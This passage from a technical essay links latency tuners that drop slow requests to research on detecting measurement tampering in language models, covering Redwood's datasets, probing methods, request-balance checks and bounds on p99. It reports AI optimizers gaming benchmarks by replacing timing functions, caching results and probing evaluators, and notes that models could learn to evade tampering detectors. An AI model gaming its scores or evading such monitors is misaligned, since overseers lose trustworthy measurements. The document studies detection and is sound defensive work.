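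**Abandoning late requests.** When the caller is still waiting, the result depends on *c*. In the earlier example, a server has five late requests and five new ones, and each takes one second to serve. Serving all ten in order adds 55 seconds of waiting in total. Dropping the late ones reduces this to 15 seconds plus 5*c*, so abandoning them passes only if losing an answer is less bad than waiting eight more seconds for it. For the live video that Zhao and colleagues consider, a late answer is useless, so dropping the request loses nothing. In a chat, most people would probably rather wait than lose the answer.

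The server could also answer the new requests first and the late ones afterwards. The new ones would still meet their target and every request would get an answer, at least if no more requests arrived. The queue that Cinnamon replaced in Uber's databases switched to this order under heavy load.

If a tuner reduces only the number of simulated users in the test, its gain should disappear when the original and tuned configurations receive requests on the same schedule. If the tuner also limits concurrency on the live service, the engineer has to count the requests that wait or fail there.

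A test can also lighten the load by accident. Lysenstøen found that an early version of SLO-Guard's test sent each request only after the previous one had returned, although its settings specified several at once. After this was corrected, SLO-Guard's best latencies varied much less between runs than those of random search, a difference that had not been visible under the lighter load.

The counting test gives no clear answer when people disagree about *c*, but engineers can still use it to find the value of *c* at which the decision changes, such as the eight seconds above. Bouncer could also pass the test on average while refusing nearly all slow queries, so engineers should repeat the calculation for each type of request.

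It may also be unclear what counts as an offered request. If a server refuses a request and the client's retry succeeds a second later, counting requests gives one failure and one success, although the user got an answer after a short delay. In a closed-loop test, someone has to decide whether users would have sent the missing requests. The counting test also can't detect false readings, because it only checks for missing values.

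### Whether the definition requires intent

*Oliver Daniels-Koch's Shortform* notes that tampering "is not yet formally defined" in this research. Roger and colleagues provide a glossary, but its terms overlap. Specification gaming means doing something bad that scores well under the reward as its designers wrote it. Reward tampering means receiving a high reward when the written definition would give a low one. Measurement tampering can be either, depending on how the reward is worded. Faking the sensors is specification gaming if the written reward is for the appearance of a diamond, but reward tampering if it is for an actual diamond.

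The same ambiguity affects tuners. If the written goal is a low p99 among completed requests, dropping slow ones is specification gaming. If the goal is a low p99 among all offered requests, but the software leaves out failures, dropping slow requests resembles reward tampering. The label depends on how the design document defines the goal, even though users experience the same thing in both cases.

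In the glossary, the quality of the measurements sets measurement tampering apart. There must be several, and they must be robust enough that they cannot all fail together by chance. This requirement excludes a loophole in a single weak metric, which answers part of the objection. It does not establish how robust the measurements must be, and Daniels-Koch asks whether human feedback would qualify.

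Latency figures are often not independent of each other, since the mean and the p99 are computed from the same list of requests. If measurement tampering requires independent checks to fail, dropping slow requests is usually specification gaming through a selected sample. It comes closer to tampering only if separate checks, such as a client's own log, fail as well.

In the glossary, tampering is also purposeful and requires "some 'intention'". Yet Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the examples in their datasets without an AI that had any incentive to tamper, which is why they call the datasets toy versions. DeepMind (2020) describes specification gaming without requiring such intention, and mentions only the designer's.

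Intent matters because a system that deliberately hides dropped requests may look for another way to hide them once engineers add a check. But a definition of tampering that requires intent would exclude hill climbers, which don't know what they have done, even when their changes leave the same users without answers.

For tuners, it is more practical to ask whether the search kept a change because of the missing requests. A shorter timeout that wins only because the score leaves out failed requests gains an advantage from them, whether a hill climber found it by trial or a language model planned it. A faulty clock that affects every candidate equally is a measurement error but favors none of them. Engineers can check whether missing requests decided the result by scoring the candidates again with every offered request included.

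## How measurement tampering detection works on language models

Engineers need a complete record of the offered requests to rescore a tuner's candidates with every request included. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, studied a harder situation, in which nobody can check the true outcome and all the available measurements might be wrong. They founded the study of measurement tampering detection, introducing four datasets and comparing several techniques on them. The most successful technique looks for signs of tampering in a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.

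### Inputs, measurements and hidden outcomes

Each case in the datasets has an input, which is text that describes some actions, such as a short program. It also has several measurements, which are yes-or-no checks on the result, and an outcome, which is whether the result was actually good. The detection techniques never use the outcome in training.

In the trusted set, every measurement matches the outcome, but in the untrusted set, the measurements can be positive even when the outcome is bad. A case with all positive measurements is a real positive if the outcome is good and a fake positive if it is not. The detector has to tell real positives from fake ones.

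A developer might end up with two such sets after training an AI in two stages. At first the AI imitates people, who understand its actions well enough to rule out tampering. Later it learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward, and its actions may become too complicated for people to follow. People can't label some of these later cases because they don't know the outcomes.

Another option is to ask a language model whether the outcome was good. Roger and colleagues think this would work on at least some of their datasets. They did not rely on it because a model that understands a situation better than people do might still answer with what people would believe.

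A detector gives each case a score, and a higher score means that the case looks more like a real positive. The measure of success is:

AUROC = probability that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake positive

Suppose two real positives score 0.9 and 0.6, and two fake positives score 0.7 and 0.2. The real positive scores higher than the fake one in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The researchers also trained classifiers on the true outcomes to estimate the highest score a technique could reach.

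### The diamond dataset

The vault example comes from the diamond dataset. Each input is a Python program with a vault, a list that initially contains one diamond. A "protector" and then a "robber" run code that can change the list and the functions that inspect it. The outcome is good if the list still contains a diamond at the end. The measurements are the three checks on shine, hardness and the printout. The first two are positive if the greatest value in the vault is 5.

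The case with the rock is a fake positive. The protector's code inserts the rock at the front of the list, then replaces the shine function with one that always returns 5 and the printing function with one that always prints a diamond. The robber then calls `pop()`, which removes the last item in the list, the diamond.

A real positive can look similar. In one example, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list, so the robber's `pop()` removes the glass and the diamond stays.

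If the protector in the fake positive had not replaced the printing function, the printout would have shown a rock, while the other two checks would still have been positive. The most successful detection technique learns from disagreements like this.

Roger and colleagues generated the programs from 29 easy templates, which never produce a fake positive by themselves, and 76 hard ones. Trusted programs use only easy templates, and untrusted programs use both kinds. The training data has 5,000 trusted cases, half of them with the diamond still in the vault, and 20,000 untrusted cases:

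| Untrusted cases | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 40% | 8,000 |
| Fake positives | 10% | 2,000 |
| All measurements negative | 35% | 7,000 |
| Measurements disagree | 15% | 3,000 |

The test data has a higher share of fake positives (40%) to make the comparison more precise. It also leaves out programs where the diamond is present but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. A detector is therefore never tested on cases that combine a good outcome with partial tampering, although these made up half of the generated data.

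### The other three datasets

| Dataset | Hidden outcome | Measurements | Trusted cases | Training cases | Share of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | An AI meets its profit target | An auditor's three inquiries | Stories in very simple English | 3,825 | 13% |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three properties of an edited version | Conditions without misleading edits | 5,313 | 2% |
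| Function correctness | A program is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Functions of at most four lines | 113,560 | 4.5% |

In the stories, an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines transactions. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and its answers to questions about them determine both the measurements and the outcome. Some untrusted stories are deliberately confusing. For example, the AI may earn real profits by hacking, or outsiders may try to make a successful AI look like a failure.

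The text properties dataset is more artificial. Each input has a text and a list of editing rules, and the outcome is whether the text meets the condition in the last rule. If it does, a language model adds expressions of joy, some predictions and a reference to a movie. The three measurements are whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a movie reference. Other rules can add similar material, so all three may be positive even if the text doesn't meet the last rule's condition.

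The function correctness dataset is the closest to ordinary software testing. For example, a function that should add two numbers might instead return twice the first number. It would pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, but it is a fake positive because it would fail on 1 + 2.

### Probing for evidence of tampering

The most successful technique trains a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. On the diamond dataset, it works as follows:

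1. Fine-tune a language model on all 25,000 cases to predict each measurement and whether all of them will be positive. The model sees the program, but not the results of the checks.
2. Freeze the model. For each case, record the activations *h* at the point in the text where the model predicts whether all the measurements will be positive.
3. Select the 5,000 trusted cases, which contain no tampering, and the 3,000 untrusted cases whose measurements disagree. Leave out the other 17,000.
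4. Train a probe to separate these two groups. The probe computes a score *s* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimize the average loss, which is −log *s* for a trusted case and −log(1 − *s*) for a case with disagreeing measurements.
5. Apply the probe to untrusted cases where all the measurements are positive. A low score suggests tampering.

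The probe never trains on a fake positive, so it can detect one only if complete tampering produces activations similar to those for partial tampering. This is plausible for the vault because a program that fakes all three checks differs by only one line from a program that omits the printing function. A model that tracks what the code does may therefore represent the rest of the tampering the same way in both programs.

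The probe could instead learn to predict whether the measurements will disagree. That would separate the training groups perfectly but would not detect fake positives, because their measurements all agree. Roger and colleagues produced this failure in a variant of the stories dataset. They added a passage to each input stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether the auditor would see evidence of tampering. The probe no longer worked, presumably because it relied on the added passage. Training the entire model to predict evidence of tampering, without first training it on the measurements, worked much better and reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions.

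The choice of training cases also matters. When the researchers added untrusted cases with only negative measurements as further untampered examples, the probe worked about as well on the diamonds but not on the stories. Adding the untrusted positives as untampered examples failed on both, because some of those positives were fake.

### Other techniques

The simplest alternative is to fine-tune a model on only the trusted set to predict whether all the measurements will be positive. In the trusted set, all the measurements are positive exactly when the diamond is there, so the training data cannot determine which of the two the model learns to predict. The technique works only if the model learns to predict whether the diamond is there. Another baseline uses the measurement predictor, in the hope that its predictions are more confident for real positives.

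"Dirtiness" probing separates trusted positives from untrusted positives, both real and fake. It relies on fake positives differing more from the trusted positives than real untrusted ones do.

Probing after concept erasure removes information about the measurements from the activations. It first finds the average activations of untrusted cases with all measurements positive, and subtracts the average for the other untrusted cases. If *n* is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the technique replaces each set of activations *h* with:

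*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *n*)*n*

This removes the part of *h* that lies along *n*. A new probe then learns from the trusted cases to predict whether all the measurements will be positive. Since the most direct information about the measurements is gone, the probe may have to rely on information about the diamond.

Exclusion fine-tuning changes how the model itself is trained. The model still learns to predict each measurement on all the data. But when it learns to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, the training data leaves out the untrusted positives, which include the fakes. The hope is that this combined prediction will depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering.

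This explanation is probably wrong, or at least incomplete. On the diamonds dataset, exclusion fine-tuning had an AUROC of 0.89, while a simpler version that only trained the combined prediction on the same restricted data reached 0.90.

### Results

Probing for evidence of tampering was the best technique overall on the diamonds dataset, although concept erasure did better when the ratio of fake to real positives was high. In one analysis by Roger and colleagues, the evidence probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.91 for dirtiness probing. Four techniques beat the simple baselines.

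The paper is inconsistent about the remaining gap. Its results section says that no technique comes close to a probe trained on the true outcomes, but its summary table and discussion describe the best techniques as nearly matching that probe. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, the gap for the evidence probe was at most 0.07 in that analysis.

The evidence probe also did best on the stories, followed by dirtiness probing and concept erasure. A probe trained only on trusted stories scored below 0.5, so it tended to rank the fake positives above the real ones. A classifier trained on the true outcomes was nearly perfect on the stories, so the information needed to tell real positives from fake ones was available to a better technique. On text properties, the evidence probe clearly beat the baselines but remained well below the ceiling.

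On function correctness, no technique did better than the simplest baselines. This was partly because the models could not predict the test results well, and even training on the true outcomes gave poor results. Disagreement between tests is also weak evidence of tampering, because an ordinary bug can make a function fail one test and pass the others. A probe trained on such cases may learn to recognize bugs. A model might also predict each test's result from errors in the lines of code that the test uses, without determining whether the whole function is correct.

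To use a detector in practice, someone has to choose a cut-off score without knowing which cases are fake. For the diamonds, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of the untrusted positives, treating the lower curve as the fakes, and chose a cut-off meant to let 5% of fake positives through. The actual share was 3.8% for the evidence probe and 3.5% for dirtiness probing. They expect choosing a cut-off to be harder with real data, where the scores may form more than two clusters.

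The diamond results may also depend on how the programs were made. When the researchers replaced Python keywords and common words with random letters, the techniques worked about as well as before. This suggests that the models relied mostly on patterns in the generated programs rather than on prior knowledge of Python. Detection also worked about as well on templates held out of the training data, but those templates came from the same handwritten collection.

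Other researchers have made little use of the datasets since 2024. The main exception is *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), which tested a new method on the diamond and story datasets. The method trains two classifiers that agree on the trusted cases but disagree on some untrusted ones, in the hope that one learns the outcome and the other learns the measurements. The evidence probe still had the highest AUROCs, 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories.

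Daniels and colleagues give the original results as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that random differences in training the measurement predictor explain the change, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. The evidence probe's ranking therefore replicated better than its exact scores. Their own method came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds without using the untrusted measurements, so it may be useful when tampering never leaves conflicting results.

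### Why tampering might be recognizable

Roger and colleagues have two reasons to hope that tampering can be told apart from real success. The first is that failed tampering may leave evidence. If an AI hacks one of two cameras that watch a diamond, the videos conflict. If it honestly tries to protect the diamond and fails, both cameras usually show that the diamond is missing. Evidence probing relies on this difference.

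This reasoning has limits because some forms of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail, and outsiders can also cause conflicting measurements. The method also cannot easily distinguish an AI that tampers with the measurements from one that successfully defends them against outsiders.

The other reason is that a real outcome and a fake one connect the measurements in different ways. If the diamond is in the vault, its presence explains the shine, the hardness and the printout. If the protector fakes all three, they agree only because the code made each of them look right. A model that predicts the measurements might therefore use one shared computation about the diamond for real positives and separate computations for fakes, and exclusion fine-tuning tries to exploit this difference.

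The researchers believe that the diamonds and stories datasets have both the shared cause and the evidence left by failed tampering, though that evidence is less realistic in the diamonds. Text properties has the shared cause but not the evidence, because its measurements can also disagree by chance. Function correctness lacks the evidence and may lack the shared cause too.

This matches the results fairly well, but the accuracy of the models' predictions could also explain them. The models predicted individual measurements with AUROCs of 0.97 on the diamonds and 0.92 on the stories, but 0.84 on text properties and 0.77 on function correctness. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of accurate prediction from that of the evidence tampering leaves behind.

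A follow-up post by the same team, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, compares tampering detection with the broader problem of training a strong AI under a supervisor who understands less than the AI does. The post argues that tampering detection is more likely to succeed because it can use these two properties, but concedes that the team has no precise definition for determining whether a dataset has them.

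One commenter on the post objected that training an AI against a tampering detector also trains it to avoid detection. The team replied that a detector based on the model's internals might keep working as the model becomes more capable. They could not test this in their experiments, because no AI was trying to evade the detector.

### Predictions made for unusual reasons

The idea of looking for different causes behind the same measurements came partly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed checking whether a model makes a prediction for the normal reason. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal information that it represents internally but does not report.

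The proposal starts with cases where a diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Researchers would find an explanation of how the model's internal computations lead it to predict those images. When the model predicts the same images in a new case, they would test whether the explanation still applies. If a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect copy between two frames of video, the images stay the same, but the normal explanation that a stable object reflected the light no longer holds.

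Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC wanted to detect cases that the model processes in an unusual way, even if the input looks normal. An unusual input that the model processes normally would not count. But ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and no method for finding one in a large model. Evidence probing avoids this problem by learning from cases where the measurements disagree.

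A model might also reach the same prediction in two ways that nobody can efficiently tell apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and passes *n* if dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves the remainder *a*. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

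Someone who had only the Fermat test could not tell 561 from a prime. Better tests exist, so this is not a true example of indistinguishable mechanisms, but mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before finding them. A model could similarly predict good measurements without representing whether they are genuine, which would leave no such representation for a probe to detect. The post gives roughly a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

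Later experiments on language models have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found no detector that worked on all their models and tasks.

### What the method assumes

Evidence probing depends on the following assumptions, several of which are doubtful for a hill climber that stores only settings and scores:

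1. **There are several measurements, or one detailed one.** A single yes-or-no result cannot conflict with anything. A video can be enough, because its parts can be inconsistent with each other.
2. **The measurements are reliable without tampering.** If they often fail by accident, disagreement between them is weak evidence, as in the function correctness dataset.
3. **Some cases are known to be free of tampering.** They must also be similar enough to the untrusted cases for the probe to learn something that applies to both.
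4. **Tampering sometimes fails visibly.** An AI that learns to produce good measurements may leave few such cases. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a model to tamper in a safer environment.
5. **A model can predict the measurements from a description of the actions.** The description must contain enough information to do this, and the model must be capable enough to use it.
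6. **The model represents the tampering internally.** Accurate predictions do not guarantee this, and a simple probe must also be able to read the information.
7. **Complete tampering resembles partial tampering inside the model.** Otherwise the probe may learn only to predict whether the measurements will disagree.
8. **The AI has not learned to evade the probe.** Training against the detector could make this assumption false even if it was true at first.

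## Redundant measurements and consistency checks

A dropped request is missing from every latency figure computed from the same list, so those figures still agree with each other. A histogram or another percentile from that list would also overstate performance. In the diamond dataset, by contrast, partial tampering left the sensors in conflict, and the most successful probe learned from those conflicts.

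A tuner can lower the measured latency by dropping slow requests. A second measurement helps detect this if it covers a different quantity or is taken before the requests are dropped. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its book on running reliable services, recommends watching four signals: latency, traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is). When a tuner drops requests, either the error count rises or the traffic measurement shows more requests than the system answered.

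The same chapter advises engineers to track the latency of errors rather than just filter them out. Fast errors, like fast rejections, make a service look quick if engineers mix them with successful replies. But a slow error is worse than a fast one, and filtering hides it. Keeping separate latency lists for successful replies and errors avoids both problems. In the 300-request example, the list of errors would have six entries of 1.5 seconds each.

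Where a measurement is taken can matter as much as what it measures. Dan Luu's *Some latency measurement pitfalls*, based on a talk at Twitter, compares latencies recorded by servers with those recorded by their clients. For one service, the p99 was about 16 milliseconds at the server and 240 milliseconds at the client. Requests had been waiting in the networking software and operating system, and the server did not time that wait. During an incident at one cache server, the reported p99 was 0.37 milliseconds, while the actual p99 was about 580 milliseconds. More latency metrics in the server's own code would have missed the same delay.

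### The request balance

Every offered request either ends in some way or is still in progress when the measurement stops. This gives a balance that engineers can check:

offered = succeeded + failed + rejected + timed out + change in requests in progress

The last term is the number of requests in progress at the end minus the number at the start. Suppose clients offer 300 requests in 30 seconds, with four already in progress at the start and seven at the end. The logs show 288 successes, three failures, two rejections and one timeout, which add up to 294. Adding the increase of three in progress gives 297, so three requests are unaccounted for.

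No single component is well placed to count every term:

| Term | Best place to count it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | The test's schedule, or the client in a live service | A count of received requests omits those that never arrived |
| Succeeded | The client | The server may count replies that came after the client had left |
| Failed | The client or the load balancer | An error marked as a success passes unnoticed |
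| Rejected | The load shedder | The client may record the same refusal as a failure |
| Timed out | The client | The server may not know that the client gave up |
| In progress | The client, or a proxy in front of the server | The server's count omits requests that wait in the network software |

Combining counts from different sources can introduce errors. If the server counts successes and the client counts timeouts, a request whose reply arrives late is counted twice, and the total exceeds the number of requests sent. Engineers can avoid this by giving each request an identifier and recording exactly one outcome for it, as seen by the client. They also have to decide whether a retry counts as a new request.

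Request counts that add up do not rule out tampering by the tuner. In the 300-request example, the 294 successes and six timeouts account for every request, but the p99 is still misleading. The counts do show that 2% of requests are missing from it.

A request dropped before the first counter is harder to detect because it is missing from both sides of the equation. In the closed-loop test that slowed from 300 requests a minute to 120, the counts would still balance at 120, and the other 180 could be detected only by comparing the counts with a schedule fixed in advance.

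The same thing can happen in a live service. In the cache incident that Luu describes, clients that saw too many failures marked the cache server as dead and stopped sending to it for 30 seconds. A balance kept at that server could still have added up, because it would have covered only the few requests that arrived. Whatever decides to send the requests therefore has to count the offered requests, before they reach any component that the tuner can change.

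### Bounds on the true p99

Once engineers know the missing share, they can work out how far the true p99 could be from the reported one. Let *d* be the missing share and *F*ₒ(*t*) the fraction of timed requests that took at most *t* seconds. The same fraction for the missing requests, *G*(*t*), is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1. For all offered requests together, the fraction is:

*F*(*t*) = (1 − *d*) × *F*ₒ(*t*) + *d* × *G*(*t*)

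The true p99 is the time at which *F*(*t*) reaches 0.99. In the worst case, every missing request took longer than that, so *G*(*t*) = 0 and *F*ₒ(*t*) = 0.99/(1 − *d*). In the best case, every missing request was faster, so *G*(*t*) = 1 and *F*ₒ(*t*) = (0.99 − *d*)/(1 − *d*). The true p99 therefore lies between two quantiles of the timed requests:

quantile at (0.99 − *d*)/(1 − *d*) ≤ true p99 ≤ quantile at 0.99/(1 − *d*)

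*Partial identification and missing data* (2017) gives this result for any percentile and credits the general version to Charles Manski, an economist.

Suppose 50 of 10,000 requests are missing from the timings, so *d* = 0.5%. The true p99 is the 9,900th fastest of all 10,000 requests. If the missing 50 were all faster, the true p99 is the 9,850th fastest of the 9,950 timed requests, and if they were all slower, it is the 9,900th. These limits are about the 98.99th and 99.50th percentiles of the timed requests. The reported p99 is the 9,851st fastest timed request, so the true p99 could be at most one place faster in that ranking but up to 49 places slower.

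A cautious tuner would keep a new configuration only if the upper limit on its p99 is below the lower limit on the current one's. Suppose the new configuration's p99 lies between 0.7 and 0.9 seconds. The tuner would keep it if the current p99, measured with no data missing, is 1.0 second, but not if it is 0.8 seconds, because the new configuration could then be either faster or slower.

If the share of requests that are missing, *d*, is above 1%, then 0.99/(1 − *d*) is greater than 1 and the true p99 has no upper limit. This is the case in the 300-request example, where *d* is 2%. The median keeps an upper limit until half the requests are missing.

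The lower limit can still show that the p99 misses the SLO. Each of the six missing requests ran for at least 1.5 seconds before the timeout stopped it. The true p99 is the time of the 297th fastest of the 300 requests, which must be one of those six. It is therefore at least 1.5 seconds, which exceeds the SLO of 1.2 seconds.

When some durations are missing, it is always possible to calculate upper and lower bounds on the share of requests that finished within a fixed time. Creadore and Woakz (2026), in *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things*, did this for Praxa, an AI agent system that records how long its tool calls take. Of 7,505 calls that the server recorded as completed, 437 had no duration, and 98.57% of the rest took at most 30 seconds. The share for all 7,505 calls was therefore between 92.83%, if every call without a duration took longer than 30 seconds, and 98.65%, if none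 did. A target of 90% within 30 seconds would be met in either case, but a target of 95% might or might not be.

These limits allow for any pattern of missing values. Kline and Santos (2010), in *Sensitivity to Missing Data Assumptions*, consider such worst-case bounds overly conservative for most applied problems. They use a scale, *k*, for how much the missing values differ from the observed ones. For latencies, *k* is the largest gap, over all times *t*, between the fraction of timed requests that finished within *t* and the fraction of missing requests that did. At *k* = 0 the two groups have the same distribution, and at *k* = 1 the missing values can have any distribution.

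For a missing share of 2%, the formula puts the upper limit at the quantile 0.99 + 0.02*k* of the timed requests, so there is a limit only when *k* is below 0.5. In the 300-request example, by 1.2 seconds all the timed requests had finished and none of the missing ones had, so *k* is 1 and there is no upper limit.

Kline and Santos studied wage surveys, where people do not withhold their earnings to improve a score. A tuner's search favors settings that make slow requests go missing, so the pessimistic end of the scale is more realistic for tuners than for surveys. Even in the surveys, values were not missing at random. Tax records for workers in a 1973 survey showed that people with very high or very low earnings were the most likely to lack a valid answer. A client's log could serve the same purpose as those tax records, because it covers requests that the tuner's score leaves out.

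Wrong values are harder to deal with than missing ones because the record doesn't show how many there are. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) showed that a statistic can often still be bounded when some of the data are wrong. For example, if at most 0.5% of latency readings are wrong, the true p99 lies between the 98.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the recorded values. But such bounds are useless if a server sends a blank first token, because that makes every reading wrong.

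### Little's law

Little's law provides a check on average latency that does not rely on timing individual requests:

average number in progress = arrival rate × average time in the system

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof of the law. Suppose *N* requests arrive during a period of length *T*, and the system is empty at the start and at the end. Let *A* be the total time the requests spend in the system. The average number in progress is *A*/*T*, the arrival rate is *N*/*T*, and the average time per request is *A*/*N*. Since *A*/*T* = (*N*/*T*) × (*A*/*N*), the average number in progress equals the arrival rate times the average time per request, which is Little's law. It holds for any order of service, and even if the arrival rate changes during the period.

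If a proxy counts 12 requests in progress on average over a long window, and 10 arrive per second, the average time is 1.2 seconds. Now suppose that the tuner's score includes 98% of the requests and reports an average of 0.6 seconds. Little shows that the law also applies separately to each class of request, so the calculation can be split:

- Timed requests arrive at 9.8 per second and take 0.6 seconds, so they account for 9.8 × 0.6 = 5.88 of the 12 in progress.
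- The other 6.12 must be untimed requests, which arrive at 0.2 per second. Their average time is 6.12/0.2 = 30.6 seconds, or about 31.

The reported average was correct for the requests it covered, but one user in 50 was waiting half a minute.

Little's law can also expose a clock that starts too late. In the earlier example of a server with a full queue, 110 requests are in progress and the server completes 100 per second, so the law gives an average latency of 1.1 seconds even if the clock shows only 0.1.

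The check gives only an average, not a p99, and covers only the time that a request is included in the counter. If a server drops a request after 1.5 seconds and removes it from the count, the law gives 1.5 seconds for that request, however long the user would have had to wait for an answer. A request that the server refuses immediately adds almost nothing to the number in progress, so engineers need the request balance to notice it.

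Short tests are also more prone to end effects, which Little and Graves describe in *Little's Law*. These errors arise because some requests begin before the measured period or finish after it. For example, a request that takes 31 seconds cannot fit inside a 30-second test. The error would be small over an hour-long window.

Kim and Whitt (2013), in *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law*, use call center data and simulations to study how to estimate average waiting times that were not observed. They show how to correct for end effects and recommend reporting a confidence interval. One way to calculate the interval is to divide the record into consecutive periods and measure how much the estimate varies between them.

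The uncertainty matters because errors affect the estimate more when the missing share is small. In the example, counting 10% too many or too few requests in progress would change the estimated average duration of the untimed requests by six seconds. The average would still be at least 24 seconds, so the conclusion would stand. If the average number in progress were 6.2 instead of 12, the estimate would be 1.6 seconds, and a 10% error would change it by about three seconds, which is too much to support any conclusion.

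### Plausibility limits

Some results are suspicious because no system could achieve them. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use this idea in a benchmark from Nvidia that has 235 tasks in writing fast programs for graphics processors. For each task, they calculate a minimum running time from the hardware's specifications:

minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second)

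A program has to do the arithmetic and move the data, so it cannot finish before the slower of the two. The benchmark then scores each program by how close it comes to the minimum:

score = (*B* − *M*) / ((*R* − *M*) + (*B* − *M*))

Here *R* is the measured running time, *M* is the minimum and *B* is the time of a baseline program. A program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the minimum scores 1.

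Lin and colleagues investigate any measured time that is below the calculated minimum. They check the program for cheating, but they also review the calculation, because the minimum may be wrong. Their method considers the sizes of the inputs but not their values, so a program that legitimately exploits repeated data could run faster than the minimum.

When an AI optimizer was run on the tasks, 589 of its submissions (14.5%) were rejected for gaming the evaluation. The most common method was to compute with lower precision than the task required. Other submissions replaced the timing functions, hid work where the timer did not measure it, or stored earlier results and returned them during the timed runs.

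Checks during each run and a language model that read the code flagged the submissions behind the 14.5% figure, not the hardware minimum. Most of these tricks don't need to produce a time below that minimum. For example, if the minimum is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a program that cheats to get a time of 60 scores 0.83 while staying above the minimum.

For servers, a limit on token throughput would catch the InferenceBench server that reported 118 million tokens per second, and a minimum time for processing an 8,000-token prompt would probably catch the blank first token. But dropping slow requests tends to produce believable figures. In the 300-request example, it lowers the p99 from 2.0 seconds to at most 1.2, which a real improvement could also do.

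A limit on plausible scores can also come from experience. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) had language models write programs for CloudCast, a task about copying data cheaply between clouds, where the score is 1/(1 + cost in dollars). They read the programs and found that genuine solutions scored at most about 0.01, a cost of $99. Programs that cheated typically scored above 0.015, a cost below about $66.

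In one case, the program searched for the evaluator's functions while running and tried to use them to compare candidate solutions. Sakarvadia and colleagues now discard every score above 0.015.

This ceiling is easy to apply, and it would catch a program that reduced the best genuine cost by 90% by leaving data unsent. However, it is based on earlier programs' results, not a physical law. It would discard a real breakthrough that cost $60 and keep a cheating program that scored 0.012. Engineers who use such a ceiling for latency should therefore inspect unusually good results before discarding them, as Lin and colleagues do with times below the hardware minimum.

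### False alarms

Redundant measurements can disagree even without tampering. If two counters on a service handling 1,000 requests per second stop 50 milliseconds apart, comparing their totals gives an error of about 50 requests. The latency a client measures can also rise because the client is overloaded, even when the server is running normally.

Abandoned requests can distort several checks at once. In the Praxa records, the p99 across all calls with a recorded duration was 2,147,483,647 milliseconds (nearly 25 days), the largest number the database field could hold. A cleanup routine had closed calls that clients never reported back on and recorded their age as their latency, and 121 calls had reached that maximum. When Creadore and Woakz removed those 121, the p99 was still more than five days because other abandoned calls remained. Among calls that the server had recorded as completed,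 the p99 was 38 seconds.

Entries like these would also distort waiting times calculated with Little's law. If a server never removes abandoned requests from its count of requests in progress, the count keeps rising, and so does the calculated waiting time. An estimate of 31 seconds for the untimed requests could therefore come from slow replies or from a faulty counter. Engineers can tell which by looking up some of the requests that supposedly remain in progress.

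Too many alarms also make people ignore the real ones. Google reports that the team for its Bigtable storage system received so many alerts that it often missed problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed its latency target and turned off the email alerts while it fixed the underlying faults.

A false alarm during tuning is less disruptive than one that wakes an engineer at night, but it can still lead to rejecting a good configuration or wasting one of the few attempts available. A sensible tolerance could be set by running the original configuration several times and recording how far the measurements deviate from the balance and Little's law. A candidate outside that range is worth running again before rejecting it.

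The tolerance of a request balance should be small compared with the share of missing requests that would affect the result. Losing 1% of requests is enough to leave the true p99 with no upper limit, and a balance accurate only to within 2% cannot rule out a loss of that size.

### Blind spots that the checks share

In the checks so far, any reply counts as a success, whatever its content. If a tuner makes a server quickly return empty or shortened answers, the counts still balance, the clocks are still right and Little's law still holds. Google notes that a load balancer can catch requests that fail outright, but only end-to-end tests can detect wrong content. Engineers therefore need to compare at least some replies with known answers.

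Sensors can also fail together because the tuner controls all of them. Of the submissions Lin and colleagues rejected, 134 had replaced functions the benchmark used for timing. The benchmark now checks the memory addresses of those functions before and after each run. For a server, it is safer to keep the request counts on a machine the tuner cannot modify. Otherwise, a tuner that writes code could change the counts of offered requests and failures in the same edit.

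Averaging can hide a problem that individual sensors record correctly. Many teams at Twitter calculated a p99 for each server and then took the mean. If one server in 100 becomes ten times slower, the mean rises by only 9%, although the service's overall tail latency may rise far more. Luu found that other ways of combining the servers' percentiles were also poor approximations. If servers export histograms instead, engineers can add them together and calculate the percentile from the total.

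The checks cover only the traffic that the test sends. If the test contains no long prompts, a rule that blocks long prompts loses no requests, and every count and latency is correct. Independent replays with different traffic can expose such a rule.

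## Trusted and held-out measurements

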